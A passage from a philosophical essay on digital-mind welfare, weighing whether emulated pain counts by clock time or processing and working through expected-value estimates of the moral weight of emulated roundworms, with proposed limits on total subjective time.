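One argument is that the copies could not tell their lives apart. Mogensen asks which moments we should compare. Twenty minutes after the start, the fast copy may be middle-aged while the slow one is a newborn, so their experiences are very different. We could compare their tenth birthdays instead, but matching the lives by stage assumes that clock time doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute.

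A defender might try to avoid this by saying that two experiences are equally bad if we can pair their moments so that the subject could not tell the paired moments apart. Mogensen gives a counterexample in which a mind with almost no memory feels a perfectly steady pain, for one second in one case and for two seconds in another. We can pair each time t in the shorter pain with time 2t in the longer one, and the mind could not tell any of the paired moments apart, but the longer pain is surely worse.

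The other argument is that every copy runs the same computation, and an abstract computation has an order of steps but no speed. Mogensen answers that the missing speed is a well-known limitation of abstract models of computation rather than a fact about minds. Thinking and feeling happen in time, so a full account of them has to include how long they take.

The counterexample shows that being unable to tell two pains apart does not make them equally bad. It is a weaker objection to the view that processing matters. If the mind runs at its usual speed in both cases, the two-second pain involves twice as much processing, so that view also implies that this pain is twice as bad. The counterexample could refute the view only if the two-second pain were the one-second pain run at half speed. But then it would be just like Simone's slow copy, and someone who thinks the copies' lives are equal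 would say the same about the pains. So Mogensen has weakened the arguments for equality but has not shown that the totals differ.

### Is welfare in the subject or in the clock time?

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft paper on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, proposes the missing reason by contrasting two views of welfare. On the "container view", welfare is a valuable stuff that lives hold, so a pain that fills more clock time adds more bad stuff to the universe. On the "subject view", a pain is bad because it is bad for someone, so we should ask how much of her life it takes up.

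The draft expresses the difference as two sums. Let E(t) be how good or bad an experience is at clock time t, and let T(t) be how far the subject's mental life has progressed by then. T′(t) is the speed of that progress.

Container view: total = ∫ E(t) dt

Subject view: total = ∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

For an emulation running at a steady speed, T′ equals k. At k = 1,000, a pain of constant intensity that lasts 3.6 seconds of clock time then counts as much as the same pain lasting an hour in a living brain.

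Mogensen finds it plausible that an event feels longer when it takes up more frames, and denies only that this matters in itself for welfare. The draft goes further and argues that extra frames alone would not make an experience subjectively longer. If an upload's frames came faster while the rest of her mind kept its pace, she would see each conversation in finer detail, but it would not last longer for her, because that would require her to experience words before her brain had processed them. The draft therefore accepts the speed-of-thought theory but disputes Mogensen's use of it. If perception sped up along with thought, the world would seem to move in slow motion. That kind of speedup is less obviously irrelevant to how much pain someone goes through than the racing mind we usually picture when we imagine faster thoughts.

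An example from the cartoon *Rick and Morty* gives the view some intuitive support. A player puts on a headset in an arcade, lives an entire life as a man called Roy, and wakes up a few minutes later. Suppose you woke up and learned that your own life had been such a game. You would probably deny that your griefs and friendships had mattered only as much as a few minutes of feeling. The draft concedes that you would react the same way if the machine had merely given you false memories of a life. The cases differ because Roy's life really happened, step by step. But that is a difference in processing, and someone who counts clock time will ask why the steps matter more than the minutes.

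Mogensen responded to the draft that we might be our feelings rather than our thoughts, in which case the speed of thought wouldn't show how much of a subject there was. This worry is serious for a frightened driver, whose thoughts may speed up without her feelings doing so, but less serious for an emulation, because the processes behind her thoughts and feelings speed up by the same factor. The draft adds that we measure other brain activity by counting events rather than clock time. A brain that runs through the same events in half the time still fires the same number of neurons.

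### The gaps between ticks

A reader of Mogensen's summary raised a puzzle about computer chips. Increasing a chip's clock rate normally shortens the wait before the next step without making signals move through the chip any faster.

Suppose signals take 0.2 nanoseconds to pass through a chip after each tick of its clock. At a billion ticks a second, the chip waits 0.8 nanoseconds for the next tick. At two billion, it waits 0.3 nanoseconds. A billion ticks of an emulation's pain would take one second at the lower rate and half a second at the higher, but the chip would be active for 0.2 seconds either way. If the emulation feels nothing during the waits, both runs contain the same amount of pain, even when measured in clock time. Mogensen allows in a footnote that someone who thinks experience comes in bursts might say this about Simone's copies.

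The two measures agree only up to five billion ticks a second, when the waits disappear. Going further would require faster circuits, which would shorten the activity itself, so a supporter of clock time would say that there is less pain. On this view, two data centres could run the same emulation at the same speed and cause different amounts of suffering because they used different chips. That is surprising, though supporters of integrated information theory already accept that hardware can matter this much.

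Alternatively, an experience might continue through the waits, as a screen holds its picture until the next one arrives. But a paused upload's state also stays in memory, so if holding a state were enough for feeling it, pausing her during a headache and restarting her forty years later would give her forty years of headache. A supporter of clock time could say that experience survives waits only up to some maximum length. Lengthening the waits up to that limit would then make a pain worse, but lengthening them slightly more would eliminate it.

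Bostrom argues for subjective time in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, although he discusses desires rather than pains. He thinks a desire does not gain moral weight while an upload is suspended. Otherwise, someone who wanted to be king could strengthen his claim by sleeping dreamlessly for thousands of years. A slow upload is equivalent to a fast one that pauses between clock cycles. If long pauses add no weight, short ones shouldn't either, so the slow upload's desire should count for no more than the fast one's over the same number of cycles.

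The same reasoning applies well to pain in a digital computer, which works in steps. It is less convincing for a machine that works continuously, or for a living brain cooled until everything in it ran at half speed. Such a brain would never pause, so its pain might continue through the extra time. Clock time is most plausible as a measure for continuous minds like these.

### An hour of pain at a thousand times speed

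Suppose some activity would give a living brain an hour of steady pain. An emulation with k = 1,000 completes the same activity in 3.6 seconds. If the pain continues for an hour of clock time, the emulation goes through 1,000 hours of it, or nearly six weeks.

| What counts | Pain lasting 3.6 seconds at k = 1,000, compared with an hour at normal speed | Pain lasting an hour on the clock at k = 1,000, compared with an hour at normal speed |
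|---|---|---|
| Processing, or how much of the subject's life it fills | Equally bad | 1,000 times as bad |
| Clock time | A thousandth as bad | Equally bad |
| Clock time when the circuits are active | Between these, depending on the chips | Between these, depending on the chips |

Processing seems the best measure of subjective time for digital emulations, mainly because clock time gives strange results when a machine pauses or slows down. If clock time were the right measure, the way to make a happy emulation better off with the least computing would be to run her extremely slowly. At a millionth of normal speed, one pleasant second would last more than eleven days and need hardly any extra computing, but few people would think this was good for her.

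The case is not conclusive, so it is worth seeing what follows if we are unsure. Say that there is a 30% chance that processing is the right measure and a 70% chance that clock time is. The expected badness of an hour on the clock at k = 1,000 is then

0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 1 ≈ 301 ordinary hours.

Even someone who thinks Mogensen is probably right therefore has reason to worry about fast emulations in pain. The same uncertainty is also a reason to worry about very slow ones. At k = 0.001, an hour's worth of painful activity would take 1,000 hours on the clock, and its expected badness would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1,000, or about 700 ordinary hours of pain.

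A laboratory can often act safely without settling whether the amount of pain depends on processing or clock time. If a painful test needs a fixed number of steps, running it faster takes less time without adding steps, so the pain is less by one measure and no worse by the other. If a run must last a fixed time on the clock, a slower speed is safer because the program completes fewer steps in that time. The log should record the number of steps as well as the start and finish times, because an inspector can't work out one from the other without knowing how fast the program ran.

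## Tiny minds with vast subjective time

A laboratory's smallest emulated animals may account for most of the steps its emulations complete. A roundworm has so few neurons that a machine able to run one emulated human could instead run millions of emulated worms, or a few hundred at very high speed. Each worm probably feels nothing, and anything it does feel is likely to be faint. The worry is that a small chance of faint feeling, multiplied by enough time, could still add up to a large expected total.

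### The argument

1. An emulated worm may be sentient.
2. If it is, its experience matters more the more subjective time it lives through.
3. Subjective time is much cheaper for a small brain than for a large one.
4. So a few machines running worms could hold experience that matters more, in expectation, than that of many humans.

"In expectation" means after multiplying by the chance that the worms feel anything. The conclusion also relies on the unstated assumption that we may add up small amounts of experience and weigh the total against a human's.

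The argument applies to pleasure as well as pain. If it gives us reason not to leave a server full of emulated worms in agony, it also seems to give us reason to fill servers with contented ones, perhaps instead of spending the money on people. A company that had poisoned a river could claim to have made up for it by running emulations of happy flies. Shulman and Bostrom describe asymmetric moral views that avoid these conclusions about pleasure, on which we have strong reasons not to create bad lives but no reason to create good ones.

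### A worked example

Suppose that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its number of neurons. A human brain has 86 billion and the worm has 302, so the hardware for one human emulation could run

86,000,000,000 ÷ 302 ≈ 285 million worms

in real time. The operator could spend the same computing on speed instead. A worm with a speedup factor of a million would live through a million days in each day of clock time, or about 2,700 years. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so the example assumes special hardware.

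To say how much that day matters, we need three more inputs. Say that there is a 5% chance that living worms are sentient, and a 30% chance that the emulation keeps whatever makes them so. Say also that a worm's welfare range, the distance between the best and the worst it can feel, is 0.001 of a human's. These numbers are only illustrative. The day then counts as

0.05 × 0.30 × 0.001 × 2,700 years ≈ 0.04 human years,

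which is about 15 days. In other words, this one worm would weigh as much as 15 people living at normal speed. The 285 million worms in real time would weigh as much as about 4,300 people, on hardware that could otherwise run a single upload.

The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the answer. The input we know least about therefore matters most. The table changes one input at a time.

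| Input | Low value | A day then counts as | High value | A day then counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that worms are sentient | 0.4% | 1.2 human days | 27% | 80 human days |
| Chance that the emulation keeps it | 0.1% | 1.2 human hours | 90% | 45 human days |
| Welfare range (human = 1) | 0.0000000035 | 5 human seconds | 0.027 | 400 human days |
| Speedup that counts morally | 1 | 1.3 human seconds | 1,000,000 | 15 human days |

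The sentience figures come from Duffy's technical report *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, which used 10,000 simulations to combine several researchers' judgements with evidence about behaviour. For *C. elegans*, the median probability of sentience was 0.4%, the mean 6.8% and the 95th percentile 26.8%. The mean is much higher than the median largely because one contributor took "probably not sentient" to mean a 10–35% chance of sentience, while the others gave less than 2%. So 5% is rather generous, but using the median instead only reduces the result to about a day.

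Measuring pain by clock time means setting the speedup to 1, which reduces the 15 days to about a second. Mogensen's doubts about felt duration make this view hard to dismiss, but the argument doesn't depend on very fast worms. With the same amount of computing, the operator could run a million worms at normal speed. If each worm counts separately, together they count as much as 15 people, whether pain is measured by clock time or subjective time.

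The welfare range is the biggest problem. The table's two values for it differ by a factor of nearly eight million, and both come from seemingly reasonable extrapolations from what we know about other animals.

### How much could a worm feel?

Rethink Priorities made the best-known attempt to estimate welfare ranges. Its researchers assumed hedonism and asked what good and bad feelings are for, such as guiding decisions or helping an animal learn. They then identified over a hundred traits that should vary with the intensity of those feelings, searched the literature on 11 farmed species for evidence of them, and combined the results using several models.

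Rethink Priorities' median estimates of welfare range, adjusted for the chance of sentience, were 0.332 for chickens, 0.071 for bees, 0.013 for black soldier flies and 0.002 for silkworms, relative to 1 for a human. Rethink Priorities calls these figures placeholders. The method gave bees a larger welfare range than salmon, which the researchers find implausible. They made no estimate for roundworms and consider the method unsuitable for animals with such simple nervous systems.

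One way to fill the gap is to assume that welfare range is proportional to the number of neurons, which would make the worm's about 3.5 billionths of ours. But chickens do not fit this pattern. They have about a 390th of our neurons and, by the estimate above, a third of our welfare range. Suppose that

welfare range = (share of human neurons)^a.

The chicken figures give an exponent of a ≈ 0.185, and with that value the formula gives the worm a range of 0.027. This is a wild extrapolation, because a chicken has about 700,000 times as many neurons as a worm. But it shows how much the result depends on a single exponent that nobody has measured.

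A report by Adam Shriver for Rethink Priorities argues against using neuron counts alone. People usually defend them on one of three grounds:

- Animals with more neurons are more intelligent, and more intelligent animals matter more. Yet nobody thinks a child's pain matters less because the child would do badly on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even blunt pain, as when a patient tells herself that it will soon be over.
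- More neurons produce more feeling. Brain scans don't support this. Some studies link greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker region of cortex, while others link more pain with less brain volume. The pattern of activity seems to matter more than the number of active cells.
- Abilities relevant to welfare require a minimum number of neurons. This is true, but bees recognise objects across different senses, and even play, with far fewer neurons than scientists once thought such abilities required. It is better to test for the abilities directly.

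Shriver concludes that neuron counts should be one factor among several. That seems right for comparing chickens with bees, but for a worm, the minimum number of neurons needed for pain is especially important. Shriver suggests that pain requires at least some representation of the body in space, some way to register intensity, and some connection to behaviour. A bee has plenty of neurons for all of these, but it is unclear whether a worm's 302 are enough. If they are not, the worm's welfare range is zero.

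There is also reason to doubt the method that favours small animals. Rethink Priorities recorded each trait as present or absent, which it acknowledges is coarse. A worm that backs away from heat and a person who dreads a second burn both avoid pain, but the worm may do so with only a few cells, so a checklist will tend to overstate how similar simple animals are to us.

The high estimate can still dominate the result for someone who doubts it. If someone gives it a one in ten chance of being right, and otherwise thinks that welfare is proportional to neurons, the worm's expected welfare range is about 0.0027, nearly three times the figure in the worked example. Almost all of that comes from the theory this person thinks is probably false. The results of such calculations tend to depend mostly on the most generous theory that hasn't been ruled out, which is a reason to be careful about acting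 on them directly.

Even a correct welfare range can understate how bad an animal's worst pain is. If human feelings ranged from −50 to 50 and a worm's from −0.09 to 0.01, the worm's range would be 0.001 of ours, but its worst pain would be 0.0018 as bad as our worst, nearly twice that fraction. Rethink Priorities assumes for simplicity that feelings extend equally far in both directions, but nobody knows whether that is true of worms.

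### Are small minds a cheaper source of welfare?

Shulman and Bostrom generalize the question about size. Larger minds cost more to build and presumably matter more. If welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get larger, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the most welfare. If it grows faster, a few giant minds do. In the formula above, with cost proportional to the number of neurons, tiny minds produce more welfare when a is less than 1, and giant minds do when a is more than 1.

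When a is exactly 1, minds of every size produce the same welfare for the same money, and the doubts about sentience decide the matter. The 285 million worms would then count as only

285,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.0000000035 ≈ 0.015 people.

Anyone who thinks welfare is proportional to neuron count can therefore reject the argument, at least when the hardware could otherwise run a conscious upload.

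Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. Much of the human cortex processes fine visual detail, yet a blind person is as aware as someone with perfect sight and matters as much. So even if human size were ideal, a more efficient design would be possible at that size.

The same suspicion applies to the worm, since nobody designed it to be the most efficient size either. If smaller systems always produce more welfare for their cost, a circuit of ten neurons would be a better investment than a worm, and a thermostat might be better still. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness, once stated precisely enough to program, seem to allow extremely simple conscious systems. I think this is a serious problem for the argument. Either there is a threshold below which nothing feels, in which case the worm may well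 be under it, or the argument also favors devices that hardly anyone can take seriously as conscious.

An emulated worm needs a body and something to crawl through, and simulating these could take more computing than simulating its nervous system. If they took a hundred times as much, the hardware for one human brain would run about 2.8 million worms instead of 285 million, and the worms would count as 43 people instead of 4,300. The conclusion would still hold.

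### Do exact repeats add anything?

The cheapest way to run 285 million worms is to run the same file in the same virtual dish 285 million times. Bostrom calls the view that each run has its own experience "Duplication" and the view that all the runs share one experience "Unification". If Unification is true, all 285 million runs together contain only as much experience as one worm.

Besides the moral argument that copying a brain in pain creates more pain, Bostrom makes an argument about evidence. Suppose the universe is so large that every possible human experience occurs somewhere. Astronomers measure the background temperature of space as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but somewhere others see a reading of 3.1 through a freak error. We trust our own reading because correct ones are far more common. If identical experiences count only once, as Unification holds, correct readings would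 be no more common than freak ones, and our observation would give us almost no evidence about the temperature. Bostrom also finds it odd that, under Unification, your brain could stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a state that another brain in a distant galaxy had already been in.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends Unification with a thought experiment in which surgeons gradually exchange the parts of two identical brains at opposite ends of a table. If you were one of the brains, you would end up at the other end without moving, so Zuboff infers that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this may be a puzzle about who you are, but there could still be two streams of experience throughout.

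Small variations between the dishes would not entirely avoid the issue. With 302 neurons, a worm may be capable of only a limited variety of feelings. Suppose it had a million possible feelings, each lasting a second. An emulated worm running a million times faster than a living one could feel them all in one second of clock time, and under Unification nothing it felt afterwards would count. Living worms would probably have felt everything already, so no emulated worm could ever add any pain. This conclusion is very hard to accept, which seems a good reason to count repeated pains separately. Kent's intuition about the value of variety may still apply to repeated pleasures.

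Counting runs may still give the wrong total amount of experience. Bostrom imagines a computer with unreliable parts that completes a program without a mistake by luck. He argues that experience should fade out smoothly as the parts become more random, so that a machine could have, say, 0.85 of an experience. Pain would feel just as intense, but there would be less of it. If this strange idea is right, it would affect the count for worms emulated on cheap, error-prone chips.

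### One long life or many short moments?

At a million times normal speed, an emulated worm would live its three-week lifespan in less than two seconds. A day of clock time would contain nearly 48,000 complete worm lives, one after another, so "two thousand seven hundred years of pain" would not resemble the suffering of a prisoner who has forgotten what freedom was like. The operator could switch off ageing and keep a single worm alive, but this probably would not make much difference to the worm.

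A long prison sentence is terrible for a human largely because the prisoner connects each day to her past and future. She dreads tomorrow, misses her children and knows that her youth is going. Worms can get used to repeated disturbances and associate a taste or a temperature with other events, but nothing suggests that a worm could look back over a bad year or fear another, so the 999 years before it would not make its thousandth year any worse.

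The pain still matters. A patient with severe amnesia who is in pain for an hour should have a painkiller, even if she forgets each moment as it passes. She suffers for the whole hour, although she can remember only a moment of it. So a hedonist can still add up the worm's moments. Someone who thinks that welfare depends on desires, projects or the shape of a whole life will find much less to add. They would see the fast worm's life as a very large number of brief feelings with hardly anything to unite them.

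### Can small harms add up to a large one?

In a well-known example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a technician is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many millions are watching, because the viewers' disappointments don't add up to something that outweighs his pain.

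If that is right, there is a limit to what the pain of many worms can outweigh. With a welfare range of 0.001, a worm's worst possible pain would be about a thousandth as intense as a person's. A rescuer who left someone in agony to spare 285 million worms would be making the same mistake as one who waited for the match to end.

A defender of the argument could reply that we do add up small pains within one life. Many people would choose a minute of agony at the dentist over ten years of mild toothache. If the fast worm is one individual with 2,700 years of discomfort, its moments ought to add up in the same way. But the toothache matters so much partly because one person has to live with all of it. The worm's moments are so loosely connected that they resemble the television viewers more than the years of one patient's life, so it seems hard to justify adding them up as one individual's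 suffering.

Limits on adding up harms also have problems. A strict ban on adding up small benefits would rule out a lot of ordinary policy. For example, societies build motorways knowing that some people will die on them, mainly because millions of others will save a little time. This may be unjust, but few people think so.

These limits also apply only when a small harm competes with a much larger one. If a laboratory leaves a painful program running all night because nobody wrote the line of code to stop it, the laboratory could have prevented that pain without leaving any human in agony. Scanlon's example gives us a reason not to sacrifice people to worms, but it doesn't justify being careless with them.

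### Small chances and very large numbers

Another objection is that the argument exploits a tiny probability. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) compares such reasoning to Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for $10 and promises to bring back $20 tomorrow. You don't believe him, so he promises more. However sceptical you are, there may be some sum so large that standard decision theory implies that you should hand over the money. Sebo calls the version with very small animals "Pascal's bugging", where a huge population makes up for an extremely low chance that any of them is sentient.

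The worked example is not much like Pascal's mugging, because its inputs give the emulation a 1.5% chance of being sentient (0.05 × 0.30). Governments reasonably build flood defences against risks of about 1% a year. If we use the median figure of 0.4% for living worms instead of 5%, the chance falls to about one in 800, which is still far from astronomically small. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a billion can fairly refuse to multiply it by an enormous number of worms, but it is not obvious how anyone could be that confident that the emulation isn't sentient.

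A better reason to hesitate over the expected total is that, if the worms are all copies of one emulation, either all of them are sentient or none are. The server with 285 million worms then has a 98.5% chance of containing no feeling and a 1.5% chance of containing as much as 285,000 people do. The expected total of 4,300 describes neither case. Someone who mainly wants to avoid doing something terrible will be troubled by the 1.5%, while someone deciding how to spend a charitable donation may reasonably prefer to do some good for certain.

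### The rebugnant conclusion

Sebo's main argument starts from a puzzle of Parfit's. Two million people with 999,999 units of pleasure each seem better than one million people with a million units each, since everyone is almost as happy and there is nearly twice as much pleasure. The same reasoning supports doubling the population again with one unit less per person, and so on until an immense population has one unit each. Parfit called this conclusion repugnant. Sebo's "rebugnant conclusion" replaces the barely happy people with insects. If enough ants would have more pleasure in total than a smaller population of humans, a utilitarian should prefer to create the ants, other things being equal.

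We can avoid this conclusion by giving up part of utilitarianism. If we reject hedonism, human and ant welfare may not be comparable. We could also deny that the world with the greatest total welfare is best, or that we have to bring about the best world. Sebo thinks accepting the conclusion is better than giving up any of these claims. He adds that human self-interest would lead us to find the conclusion absurd even if it were true.

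But Sebo expects utilitarians to avoid much of it in practice. We know little about how to give insects good lives, and wild insects have huge numbers of young, most of which die early. The long-term future of all animals probably also depends on how humanity fares. Sebo also thinks even utilitarians should make decisions within a framework that includes rights, virtues and relationships, because trying to maximise welfare directly tends to go wrong.

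The reply about ignorance is much weaker for emulations, because a programmer controls everything that happens to an emulated worm and can easily stop the emulation, whereas nobody can manage the lives of the ants in a forest. Sebo suggests that the largest and happiest future populations would probably be artificial. The reply about human survival is stronger, since emulated worms depend on people to build and govern the machines. But it makes human welfare important partly as a means to the welfare of worms, which many people will find at least as strange as the original conclusion.

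The argument about emulated worms also applies to living ones. Sebo cites an estimate that there are 10²³ to 10²⁴ neurons on Earth, and that nematodes, the group that includes *C. elegans*, may have most of them. If nematodes have just a third of the lower figure, there are around 10²⁰ of them. With a 5% chance of sentience and a welfare range of 0.001, they would together outweigh the human population by more than 600,000 to one. No server could make a noticeable difference to that total. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore already think that living nematodes matter more than humanity. If they can't believe that, they should be equally doubtful about emulated worms on a server.

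In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of recent books by Birch, Sebo and Webb Keane, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) argue only that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves to rank far lower among our priorities. They note that one could find this absurd enough to reject the principles. That seems the more reasonable response to the full conclusion about the worms. The argument for it relies on a guessed welfare range and a controversial view about adding up moments, and it leads to the same conclusion about garden soil. We can reject that conclusion and still give worms some weight. A 1.5% chance of causing pain is enough to justify precautions that take almost no money or effort.

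### Protections that would suit a worm

Civil rights would be useless to an emulated worm. It has no plans that require property, and it can't understand a contract or instruct a lawyer. Giving emulated worms the vote would let whoever owned the most servers decide elections. A right against copying protects an upload's secrets and her control over her own life, but a worm has neither. A right to life could do harm. If stopping a worm counted as killing it, a laboratory with 285 million of them could never switch off the machine, and the possible suffering would grow for as long as it ran.

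What might matter to a worm is how it feels while it is running. Bradley and Saad, whose work on the ethics of making emulations safe came up earlier, have also proposed a strategy for preventing digital suffering, which they call Access Monitor Prevent. It has three steps:

1. Access: Build an advanced digital system only if it passes a test that lets us infer its experiences from the way it functions.
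2. Monitor: Find out which functional states the system is likely to enter when it is in use.
3. Prevent: Keep it out of states that work like suffering.

A system passes the test if a series of small changes could turn a normal human into it while preserving the fine details of how the person functions. If it passes, an argument like Chalmers's about switching between two circuits suggests that it has the same experiences as the human. The strategy therefore suits human emulations well, and Bradley and Saad see this as a moral reason to prefer emulation to other ways of building digital minds.

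An emulated worm would fail the test, since no function-preserving series connects it to a human. Starting the series from a living worm wouldn't help much, because Chalmers's argument needs a rational, attentive subject, and a worm might not notice any change. At best we could conclude that the emulation feels whatever the living worm feels, which may be nothing. If worm emulations count as advanced systems, the strategy would forbid them. That would be excessive for something with 302 neurons, particularly when the emulations might replace experiments on animals that are much more likely to suffer.

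The last two steps are still useful without the first. Researchers can record which neurons fire when a living worm recoils from heat or a harmful chemical. They can then use those patterns to trigger the kind of automatic stop suggested for emulated flies, without having to decide whether the patterns are painful.

Limits on speed and limits on copies have to work together. If a rule allowed no worm to run more than a thousand times faster than life, a laboratory could get around it by running a thousand times as many worms. It would be better to limit the product,

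total subjective time = number of copies × speedup factor × clock time.

A team that needs 500 runs, each lasting ten minutes at the worm's natural pace, will use about 83 worm-hours. If somebody forgets to stop one worm running at a million times normal speed over a 60-hour weekend, it will go through 60 million. An allowance of a few thousand worm-hours, with an automatic stop at the end, would hardly affect the research and would prevent nearly all of those accidental worm-hours. A team that wanted more could ask a review board. Someone who measures pain by clock time should also want a limit on the number of copies multiplied by clock time, which would stop the team from leaving large numbers of slow worms running.

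People who disagree about almost everything else in this debate could support such limits. Shulman and Bostrom argue that humanity can thrive without creating superhumanly bad lives, and that any compromise between moral views should include measures against the ultra-efficient production of suffering, even if humans must make some sacrifices. Limits on emulated worms would require very little sacrifice. Similar limits on emulated mice would be harder to justify to a medical researcher, but mice are also much more likely than worms to feel pain.

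Public records should give total subjective time for each species, because a simple count of minds would be misleading. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. He counts AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and expects most of them to be systems like virtual friends and personal assistants. Emulated worms would hardly meet these criteria, yet a single machine big enough for one human emulation could run 285 million of them, roughly Shiller's estimate for all digital minds in the early 2030s. A regulator would learn almost nothing from a register that listed both simply as "minds". Recording the species, the number of neurons and the hours of subjective time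 would keep the register useful even if researchers later changed their estimate of a worm's welfare range by a factor of a million.
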